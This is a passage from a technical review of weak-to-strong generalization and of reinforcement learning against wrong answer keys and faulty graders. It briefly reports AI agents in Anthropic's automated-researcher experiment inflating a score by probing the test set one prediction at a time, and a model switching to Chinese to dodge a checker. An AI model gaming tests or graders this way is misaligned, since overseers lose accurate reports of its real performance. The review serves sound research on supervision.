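When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy against the true reward modelling labels often rose and then fell, well before the end of its first pass through the training data. Memorizing examples normally takes repeated passes, so the student was probably learning a pattern in the supervisor's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 5 points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires true labels. Choosing the stopping point by agreement with the weak labels gave a PGR about 10 points lower on the language tasks.

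Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Independent errors cannot produce this on yes-or-no questions if the supervisor is right more than half the time. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and a student is right on 80%, they would agree on only 62% if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 80%, both must be wrong on 15%, so the student has copied half of the supervisor's errors.

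More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even though they have more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may find it hard to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models when fine-tuning data is limited.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

To reduce copying, the team gave the student some credit for staying with its own answer. For a yes-or-no question, let f be the student's probability of yes and w the supervisor's. Let h be the student's own answer, which is 1 if f is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The *auxiliary confidence loss* is

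L = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h),

where CE is cross-entropy and α sets the weight of the student's own answer. During the first fifth of training, α rises steadily from zero to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore learns the task from the labels before its own answers count for much. The threshold changes with each batch so that exactly half the examples count as yes, because the datasets contained equal numbers of yes and no answers.

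Training with this formula is equivalent to training on a single soft label, (1 − α)w + αh. The gradient with respect to the student's *logit*, the number the student converts into a probability, is f minus that soft label. Training lowers the probability of yes when the gradient is positive and raises it when the gradient is negative.

Suppose the true answer is yes, but the supervisor gives yes a probability of only 0.2. The student leans towards yes, so h = 1.

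| α | Soft label | Gradient if the student gives yes 0.9 | Gradient if the student gives yes 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.2 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Raising α to 0.75 reduces the push towards the wrong label to a seventh of its previous size for the student at 0.9. It reverses the push for the student at 0.7, so training makes that student more confident in yes. If the supervisor were right and the student wrong, the arithmetic would be the same and the loss would reinforce the student's mistake. The method therefore depends on the student being right in most of the cases where it confidently disagrees with the supervisor.

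With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR across the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed with its supervisor less often, mostly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also helped little or did harm on some datasets, such as those where larger models did worse even when trained on true labels. Setting the threshold from the expected share of each answer is practical only when there are few possible answers, so the method does not carry over easily to open-ended writing.

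### Using the student's own labels selectively

The confidence loss uses the same α for every question, however much the student knows about it. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) instead trained the student to predict whether it knows the answer. They had it answer questions from other datasets and trained a classifier on whether its answers were correct. On the new task, the student trains on its own answer when the classifier gives that answer at least about an 80% chance of being right. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

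The table shows PGR for a student with 14 billion parameters, Qwen-14B, under two supervisors. GPT-2 is the weaker of the two.

| Dataset | Supervisor | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | GPT-2 | 46.0% | 61.0% | 64.8% |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 44.8% | 59.4% | 70.8% |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | GPT-2 | 3.9% | −10.8% | 14.9% |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 17.6% | 32.9% | 40.7% |
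| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | GPT-2 | 21.4% | 27.5% | 35.2% |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 21.2% | 20.9% | 44.6% |

On BoolQ, the confidence loss left the student worse than its GPT-2 supervisor, but it helped when the supervisor was better. GPT-2 answered only 64.9% of these questions correctly, so the student may have started with poor answers and then reinforced them.

The selective method had the highest PGR in every row, but it also had more information because it used true labels from other datasets. Lang and colleagues found that the classifier transferred from science questions to reading, common sense and mathematics. People could check the answers in all of these tests, but on work that nobody can check, a developer would have no direct way to find out whether the classifier still identified the questions the model could answer correctly.

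### The misfit theorem

A student's disagreement with its supervisor can be a sign of improvement. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) show why for models that predict numbers. They define the student's *misfit* as its average squared disagreement with the weak labels, and prove that under two conditions the student's gain in accuracy over its supervisor is at least as large as its misfit.

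Let t be the true function, w the supervisor's and s the student's, and let D(f, g) be the average squared difference between two functions. Training selects s from a class of functions that the student can represent, choosing the one with the smallest D(s, w). The conditions are:

- The class is *convex*, so any weighted average of two functions in it is also in it.
- The class contains the true function t.

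The theorem then states that

D(s, t) ≤ D(w, t) − D(s, w).

The proof considers what happens when the student moves a small step towards the truth:

1. Take the function s + k(t − s), where k is between 0 and 1. It is a weighted average of s and t, so it belongs to the class.
2. Its squared distance from the supervisor is D(s, w) + 2k E[(t − s)(s − w)] + k² D(t, s), where E is the average over inputs.
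3. No function in the class is closer to the supervisor than s, so this distance is at least D(s, w). Subtracting D(s, w) and dividing by k gives 2E[(t − s)(s − w)] + k D(t, s) ≥ 0.
4. As k approaches zero, the last term vanishes, which leaves E[(t − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0.
5. The supervisor's error D(w, t) equals D(s, t) + D(s, w) + 2E[(t − s)(s − w)]. The last term is not negative, so D(w, t) is at least D(s, t) + D(s, w), which is the theorem.

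For example, suppose 1 kg of rice costs $10 and 2 kg costs $20. The student can only multiply the weight by a fixed price per kilogram. The supervisor labels the two bags $16 and $22, so its average squared error is (6² + 2²)/2 = 20. The price that fits these labels best is $12 per kilogram, so the student predicts $12 and $24. Its misfit with the labels is (4² + 2²)/2 = 10, and its true error is (2² + 4²)/2 = 10. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by exactly the misfit.

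The student improves on its labels because no single price per kilogram fits both wrong labels. It still copies the part of the error that a higher price per kilogram would explain.

In experiments on artificial data and on predicting properties of molecules such as solubility, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain was close to the misfit. They suggest training a student under each of several supervisors, then choosing the student with the smallest difference between its supervisor's error and its own misfit. This method picked the best student on two of three molecular datasets. A developer would need some true answers to use it, because it requires measuring the supervisor's error.

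### When the conditions fail

If the student cannot represent the truth, disagreeing with the supervisor may make it less accurate than the supervisor. Suppose both bags of rice really cost $10, and the supervisor labels them correctly. The best-fitting price per kilogram is now $6, so the student predicts $6 and $12. Its misfit is again 10, but its error is also 10, while the supervisor's error is zero.

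Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give the exact gain for a student that finds the closest fit in a linear class like this one. The gain is the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot represent, minus the error the student would have even with perfect labels. In the last example, this is 0 − 10, a loss of 10. Charikar and colleagues also give a more general bound for a student that can come close to the truth. It adds one term that shrinks as the student's best possible fit improves, and others that shrink with more training examples.

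When the class is not convex, the small step towards the truth may lead to a function the student cannot represent. Suppose a student can answer only 0 or 10, the truth is 10, and the supervisor says 4. The student's closest available answer to 4 is 0, which gives it a squared error of 100, compared with 36 for the supervisor.

The convexity condition holds for a model that trains only a final linear layer on fixed features, but generally not when the whole network is fine-tuned. The gain still matched the misfit closely in tests with three simple non-convex classes, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to other losses, including cross-entropy. For non-convex classes, they let the student average several strong models, which leaves an error term that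 shrinks to zero as the number of models grows.

### Theory from 2025 and 2026

The misfit theorem describes a student that has finished training, so it cannot explain why accuracy peaks early. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies the training of a small network that learns its own features. The paper uses artificial images that contain easy signals, hard signals or both, much as a photograph of a dog may show its face, its tail or both. The supervisor can only guess on images that have only hard signals.

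With abundant data, the student reaches almost zero true error early in training, while it still disagrees with many of the weak labels. When training continued until the student matched all the labels, its error rose back to about the supervisor's level. This is consistent with the early peak in OpenAI's experiments. With scarce data, the student also fits the wrong labels, and whether it still does well on new images depends on how many examples it has.

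Other work examines how large the gain can be in simplified networks where only the last layer learns. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) separates the supervisor's error into *variance*, which comes from its particular training sample, and *bias*, which comes from the limits of its model and settings. When variance makes up most of the error, a suitable student's error can always fall faster with more data than the supervisor's does. According to *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the student's error can in some cases scale as the square of the supervisor's, so halving the supervisor's error cuts the student's to a quarter. In other cases the improvement is smaller or absent.

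The basic problem with imitation remains despite these results. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) points out that a language model trained to match a weaker model's word probabilities scores best by reproducing that model or a target derived from it. The paper instead adjusts the size of the strong model's updates based on how training changed the weak model.

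In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a strong model trained to match a small mathematics expert improved from 38.9% to 54.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but slipped from 26.3% to 25.9% on IFBench, which tests how well models follow instructions. The paper's own method raised the scores to 56.5% on GPQA-Diamond and 27.0% on IFBench. The IFBench differences are small, but they are consistent with a student taking on some of the expert's limitations.

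### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents looked for better ways to train on weak labels. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to choose the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing results. Their best method reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

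One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates the supervisor's errors and corrects the labels before the student trains on them:

1. It collects the strong model's own opinion of each pair of replies, using several prompts and showing the replies in both orders.
2. It estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of pairs, based on the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's opinion, how stable that opinion is and whether the two models agree.
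3. It combines the strong model's opinion with the supervisor's label by Bayes' rule, which produces a soft label.
4. It trains the student on the soft labels, uses the student's predictions to estimate the supervisor's errors again, and recalculates the labels. It does this twice.

Suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better than reply B, and the supervisor chooses B. On pairs like this one, the supervisor chooses B in 30% of cases where A is better and 90% of cases where B is better. The probability that A is better is then (0.8 × 0.3)/(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 57%, so the new label leans towards A. If the supervisor chose B in only 5% of cases where A is better, the probability would be 18%, and the new label would favour B.

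Noisy labels alone are generally not enough to estimate their error rate, so this method depends on the strong model's predictions as a second source of evidence. If the weak and strong models make the same mistake, their agreement will make the wrong label look reliable.

The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice what the human-tuned methods had reached. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the results on code. It relied heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much less accurate on code.

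In a test with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems, one of the agents' methods improved the score by half a point, which was within the range of chance. Sonnet 4's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The team had asked it only for an immediate choice between A and B, so letting it reason first might have worked better. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the error-estimation method, which had earlier reached a PGR of 0.78. The test therefore doesn't show how the method that reached 0.97 would do on a larger model.

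The 0.97 figure may also be too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, so they could select methods that happened to suit the test set. Some tried many random starting points and kept the best. Others found individual correct answers by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence that the best method works beyond the original task, though they use the same two small models.

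### Supervisors on unfamiliar data

In most of these experiments, the supervisor labels the same kind of data that it trained on. But a person may have to label less familiar data, such as when a radiologist reads scans from a new type of machine. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained the supervisor on ordinary ImageNet photographs and had it label photographs corrupted in one of 19 ways. For 11 of the 19 types of corruption, the student was less accurate than its supervisor.

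They also used three datasets with natural changes: wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from a different period. Ordinary weak-to-strong training recovered only 1.8% of the gap on average. On the satellite images, the student scored 25.7%, slightly below its supervisor's 26.2%, and the confidence loss lowered the student's score to 24.8%.

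RAVEN uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one. Training begins with examples on which all the supervisors agree, and gives them equal weight. Otherwise, an untrained student could lower its loss by giving more weight to whichever supervisor happened to resemble it. RAVEN then alternates between updating the student and the supervisors' weights.

With three supervisors, RAVEN raised the average PGR on the image datasets to 16.1%. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without using true labels to identify it. But much of the gap remained. On the wildlife photographs, the supervisor scored 43.8% and RAVEN 52.8%, against a ceiling of 94.8%.

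RAVEN raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) from 21.8% to 58.9% on a preference task where the supervisors had learned to judge helpfulness but had to label harmlessness. In the main experiments, the supervisors differed only in their random starting points. People with the same training may share more of their mistakes, and then no set of weights could remove the shared mistakes.

### Choosing between supervisors

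The most accurate supervisor does not always produce the best student. Li and Cai show that how well the student performs depends on which of the supervisor's errors it can reproduce. The rice example illustrates this. The true prices are $10 and $20, and the student can learn only a price per kilogram.

| Supervisor's labels | Supervisor's average squared error | Student's predictions | Student's average squared error |
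|---|---|---|---|
| $14 and $18 | 10 | $10 and $20 | 0 |
| $12 and $24 | 10 | $12 and $24 | 10 |
| $18 and $16 | 40 | $10 and $20 | 0 |

The first two supervisors are equally accurate, but one produces a perfect student while the other's student inherits all of its error. The third supervisor has four times as much error as either of them, yet its student is also perfect because the supervisor's mistakes cancel out when the student fits a single price.

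The developer usually does not know the true prices. If a student trained by one supervisor charges $10 per kilogram and a student trained by another charges $12, more unlabelled bags of rice will not show which is right. Li and Cai prove a general version of this by constructing two situations where the unlabelled evidence is identical but a different supervisor is better. Any method that decides without true labels whether training will improve on a supervisor must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

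A few true labels can be enough to choose among the candidate students. The number needed depends mainly on how many independent ways the candidates differ, which is at most one fewer than the number of supervisors, and not on how many features the student has. A small, carefully checked set is therefore useful even when it is far too small to train the student. The proofs cover students whose predictions change linearly with their labels, such as a final layer trained with fixed settings, but not fine-tuning a whole network.

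### Errors that are easy to predict

Burns and colleagues directly tested how the type of error affects the student. They trained simple classifiers on features that a GPT-4-family model had computed for science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. The student was only slightly more accurate than those answers. When the team replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random errors, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

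They then combined the two by adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as this supervisor had been before the random errors were added. It had averaged out the random errors, which it could not predict, but still reproduced the supervisor's predictable ones.

A more extreme test added a sentence to every question that stated the weak supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought. The student could then match the supervisor's label by copying it from the question. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original questions to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

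Future models trained on human labels may do worse than the main experiments suggest, because many of the language tasks probably resembled text the models had seen in pretraining. That could make the right answers easier to elicit than knowledge that people have never written down. The ImageNet students had learned their features without any labels and still beat AlexNet, so the gains do not depend entirely on such exposure.

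The difference in how well students can predict errors is harder to test. The GPT-4 models had no particular training in predicting smaller models' errors, and the larger ones copied fewer of those errors. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes, as the human simulator argument assumes. For such a model, a human label could be almost as easy to predict as the answer written into the question.

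## Reinforcement learning against wrong answer keys

The students in the weak-to-strong experiments trained by imitation, so every wrong label pushed them towards a wrong answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model learns from its own rollouts, so a wrong key can reinforce an error only if the model produces that error. Some wrong keys are therefore nearly harmless, and the harmful ones tend to match mistakes the model already makes.

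### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

The most common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It handles each question in four steps:

1. The model generates a group of rollouts, often 8 or 16.
2. The grader gives each rollout a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 if it does not.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's *advantage*.
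4. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Most versions also use *clipping*, which limits how far one update can change the model's probabilities. Many add a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Suppose a model answers the Sasha problem eight times. Six rollouts end in 18, which is correct, and two end in 14, the wrong answer in GSM8K's key. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58, and each wrong one has (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73.

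| Answer in the key | Advantage of the six rollouts ending in 18 | Advantage of the two ending in 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 (correct) | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 14 (wrong, and the model sometimes gives it) | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 41 (wrong, and no rollout gives it) | 0 | 0 |

The wrong key of 14 exactly reverses the advantages. The rarer answer also gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude. If only one of the eight rollouts had ended in 14, its advantage would have been +2.65.

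With a key of 41, every rollout earns zero, so no reward differs from the average and the question has no effect on the update. The same happens when every rollout matches the key.

### Inactive and active wrong labels

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label *inactive* if the model cannot generate it and *active* if it can. In the table, 41 is inactive and 14 is active. A language model gives almost any string some tiny probability, so in practice the distinction depends on whether the wrong answer turns up in a handful of rollouts. If the model gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, at least one of eight rollouts will match the label in about 34% of groups. At 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups will contain a match.

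Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, on 800 mathematics problems and replaced some of the correct labels. For inactive errors, they used strings the model was unlikely to output. For active errors, they used one of the model's wrong answers as the label after it had generated its rollouts. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests. Before training, the model scored 24.8%.

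| Share of labels that were wrong | Accuracy with inactive errors | Accuracy with active errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

With 90% inactive errors, only 80 problems had a usable label, yet the model still gained more than 11 points. With 90% active errors, it was less accurate than before training. At error rates of 50% and 70%, the two kinds of error had similar effects on mathematics, but active errors did more damage on other subjects. On three tests of science and general knowledge, the model averaged 46.7% with 70% active errors and 54.7% with 70% inactive errors.

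RLVR can work with very few usable problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), training on a single problem raised the best score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 74.0% on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems. Training on 1,209 problems raised it to 75.2%. Losing problems to inactive labels therefore need not lower accuracy much, as long as some usable problems remain.

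When half the labels were active errors, accuracy on the correctly and wrongly labelled problems rose together at first, but accuracy on the wrongly labelled ones later fell behind. Yang and colleagues attribute the early rise on wrongly labelled problems to carry-over from the correctly labelled ones, since all problems share the same parameters. Their method, online label refinement, relies on this early phase to repair labels during training.

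They also derive how many wrong labels this carry-over can withstand. Let C and W be the average strength of the push from correctly and wrongly labelled problems, and let γ measure how much of the first carries over to the second. The right answers keep gaining as long as the share of wrong labels is below

γC / (γC + W).

If the two pushes are equally strong and half of the first carries over, the limit is one-third. The result assumes the model initially gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong label.

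### How a faulty grader weakens the signal

A grader can also make mistakes when the key is right. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse what happens when such mistakes are random. Let a be the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong rollouts that earn credit, and let r be the false-rejection rate, the share of correct rollouts that do not. On average, a correct rollout earns 1 − r and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

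J = 1 − a − r.

If the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, correct rollouts receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. The difference, J, is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect grader. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong rollouts is J/σ.

Rad and colleagues then follow p, the model's probability of giving a wrong answer to a question, as training continues:

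dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. As long as J stays positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, which the paper sums up as "rate, not fate".

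They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, but false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

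The formula for J holds when the chance of a grading error depends only on whether the rollout is correct, not on the question or on which wrong answer the model gave. Even then, J alone gives the exact reduction in the signal only if the algorithm subtracts the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, because noise changes the standard deviation too.

The prediction that noise does not affect final accuracy also requires unlimited training and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty, training settles where the rewards and the penalty balance, so weaker rewards leave the model closer to where it started. This helps explain an apparent contradiction with *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which proves that noisy rewards lead to a strictly worse model. According to Gupta and Joshi, its experiments used a penalty and a fixed amount of training, and random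 errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points.

A wrong key breaks the first condition because its effect depends on the question. On a question with a wrong key, the grader rejects every correct rollout, so r is 1 and J equals −a. Both a and J are 0 if the wrong label is inactive, and J is negative if it is active. In the Sasha example, both wrong rollouts match the key, so J is −1.

Averaging J over a dataset can hide this. If 20% of the questions are like the Sasha problem and the grader is perfect on the rest, the average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which would predict steady progress to perfect accuracy. But if the model can recognize the affected questions, their label errors are predictable, and it gets more reward by reproducing them.

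### How often graders refuse correct answers

Many false rejections happen when the key is right but the grader fails to recognize a matching answer. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. The team then asked two language models to judge each rejected answer, and counted it as correct only if both accepted it. By this test, 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. The team reviewed 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

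The most common causes were differences in language, such as extra words in one answer, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. The two judges compared each answer with the stored one, so when the key was wrong, they would usually have rejected a correct answer. The audit therefore provides little evidence of how many keys were wrong.

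The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not of all correct answers. According to figures that Gupta and Joshi compiled, rule-based checkers reject about 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but 42% to 65% on general science questions. These checkers rarely accept wrong answers. One rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90.

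Wrongly rejecting correct answers matters most on hard problems, where correct rollouts are rare. When Xu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 difficult problems, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of rollouts on average. Early in training, it marked every rollout wrong for 50% of the problems, but only 35% had no correct rollout. For the other 15%, the model had found the answer but learned nothing from it, as if the key had been wrong and inactive. Using a small model to recheck rejected answers raised one model's average on four tests from 51.8% to 54.5%.

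A model may also learn to avoid the checker's rejections. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that switched to answering in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English.

### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

Several studies from 2025 suggested that RLVR hardly needs correct answer keys. Shao and colleagues, as summarized by Gupta and Joshi, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0%, close to the 75.9% it reached when no rewards were reversed.

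The second result fits the theory, since reversing 40% of rewards leaves J positive, at 0.2. The first result does not fit, because J is zero for random rewards and the model should have learned nothing from them. The model's gain must have come from something other than information in the rewards.

One possibility is that the model had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random and incorrect rewards clearly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance on MATH-500 but did little for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a test the models could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with meaningless rewards switches the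 model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

Memorized tests may not fully explain the gains, because random rewards have also helped models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that training with random rewards and clipping mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

The effect of random rewards also depends on the prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of the open model OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens with random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a math problem. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour the model already has, and some of the random updates then reinforce it.

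The cause is still in dispute. Whichever explanation is right, a higher score on an old test is weak evidence that a model has learned from its rewards.

### Correct answers in an "all wrong" dataset

Shao and colleagues also trained on labels that were supposed to be entirely wrong, and the model came within 5% of the accuracy it reached with correct labels. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports that many of those labels were right. The labels were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked as incorrect. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of them, and eight were correct. In some cases the original key listed only one of several valid answers, and in others the checker had missed that two answers were equivalent.

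To clean the dataset, they asked GPT-5 Pro to find every valid answer to each problem, then used software and a second model to compare the labels with those answers. This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems. Some correct labels may remain. If 16.4% of the original labels had been correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones only about 1% of the time. But the final manual check of 100 of the second model's decisions found no errors.

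Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9.0 points lower than after training on correct labels, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on problems from two American mathematics competitions. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. The original set contained about 2,500 correct labels, which the one-example experiment suggests is more than enough to produce a large gain.

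The wrong labels were easy to learn because the model itself had produced them. During training, the model earned about two and a half times as much reward on the wrong labels as on the correct ones, and its outputs became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". Given several attempts at each problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than it had before training.

Labels chosen at random from the integers 1 to 1,000 did even more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. This is surprising because the model would rarely produce such a label, so most of them should have had no effect. The occasional matches may explain the drop, since a single match in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.87 and is almost always a wrong answer.

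### Annotation errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang also studied errors that people had made, using BIRD, a dataset of questions about databases with an SQL query as the answer to each. They checked 600 random training examples by hand and corrected the 372 (62%) that were wrong. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions.

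The models trained on the original labels were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate. The original test set also contained many errors, so Zhu and Kang used a version in which another group had corrected 161 of the 498 examples.

This is the best evidence here about ordinary human mistakes, but it does not show how the mistakes caused the loss, because correcting the labels fixes two possible problems together. Some of the wrong queries may have been active, since a model can misread an ambiguous question the same way an annotator does. Others may have been inactive and left the model with fewer than 600 useful examples.

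### Models that tolerate their own wrong answers

The results of Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, suggest that labels matching a model's own mistakes are not always destructive. They replaced between 10% and 90% of the correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer, using only problems that the model got right at least once in 16 attempts, but not every time.

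With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most models did about as well as with correct labels. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with as many as 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models on the same subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, did worse once half the labels were wrong.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models learned in pretraining. Qwen's pretraining included a lot of mathematics, but graph puzzles are rare in pretraining data. Llama fitted wrong labels almost as quickly as correct ones, and its written reasoning often did not support its final answers, which suggests it was memorizing.

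To test this explanation, they further pretrained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then trained it on solutions that included the reasoning. The resulting model could improve even with 70% of the labels wrong, while Meta's standard instruction-tuned version could not.

### Random errors and the model's own mistakes

Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the conflict comes from comparing different kinds of error. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on random questions, the model had no pattern to learn, and the correct rewards outweighed the reversed ones. Zhu and Kang's labels were the model's own mistakes, which it could reproduce easily, and the rewards strengthened habits it already had.

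This accounts for much of the evidence, but Rahman and colleagues also used the models' own mistakes. The studies disagree less than they appear to because they made different comparisons. Zhu and Kang compared training on wrong labels with training on correct ones, and found a gap that grew from 1.5 points with 10% of the labels wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. Rahman and colleagues emphasize that models still improved on their starting accuracy. Both can be true of the same model. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a model with 70% active errors gained about ten points over its start but finished below the one with 10%.

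The share of correct labels matters as well. When 70% of the labels are wrong, the model can still learn a method from the other 30% and apply it to the mislabelled problems, but it can't do this if no labels are correct. A fixed wrong label may also stop affecting training as the model improves, because few rollouts match the label once the model rarely makes that mistake. Yang and colleagues prevented this by choosing new wrong answers from the model's current rollouts, which may be why their model collapsed at 90%.

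Random errors can also do serious damage. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. In another study in the survey, reversing the rewards of 10% of rollouts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so it is unclear how far the more reassuring results apply to other models.

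### Reward errors that are harmless or helpful

The distinction between active and inactive labels is part of a more general result. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that the effect of a wrong reward depends on how likely the model already is to produce the output. They study a simplified model that answers a single question and whose possible outputs have no features in common. Training raises or lowers a score for each output, and the score determines the output's probability. The score changes at the rate

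(probability of the output) × (its reward − the average reward).

An error on a very improbable output, as with an inactive wrong label, is therefore almost harmless because the first factor is close to zero. Giving the wrong reward to a poor output is also usually harmless if that reward is still below the average, since the output will keep losing probability. But refusing credit to a fully correct output can still do harm.

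Some errors can speed up learning. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The best output's score grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, while the mediocre one's grows at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, more than 17 times as fast. The model moves towards the mediocre output and can stay there for a very long time.

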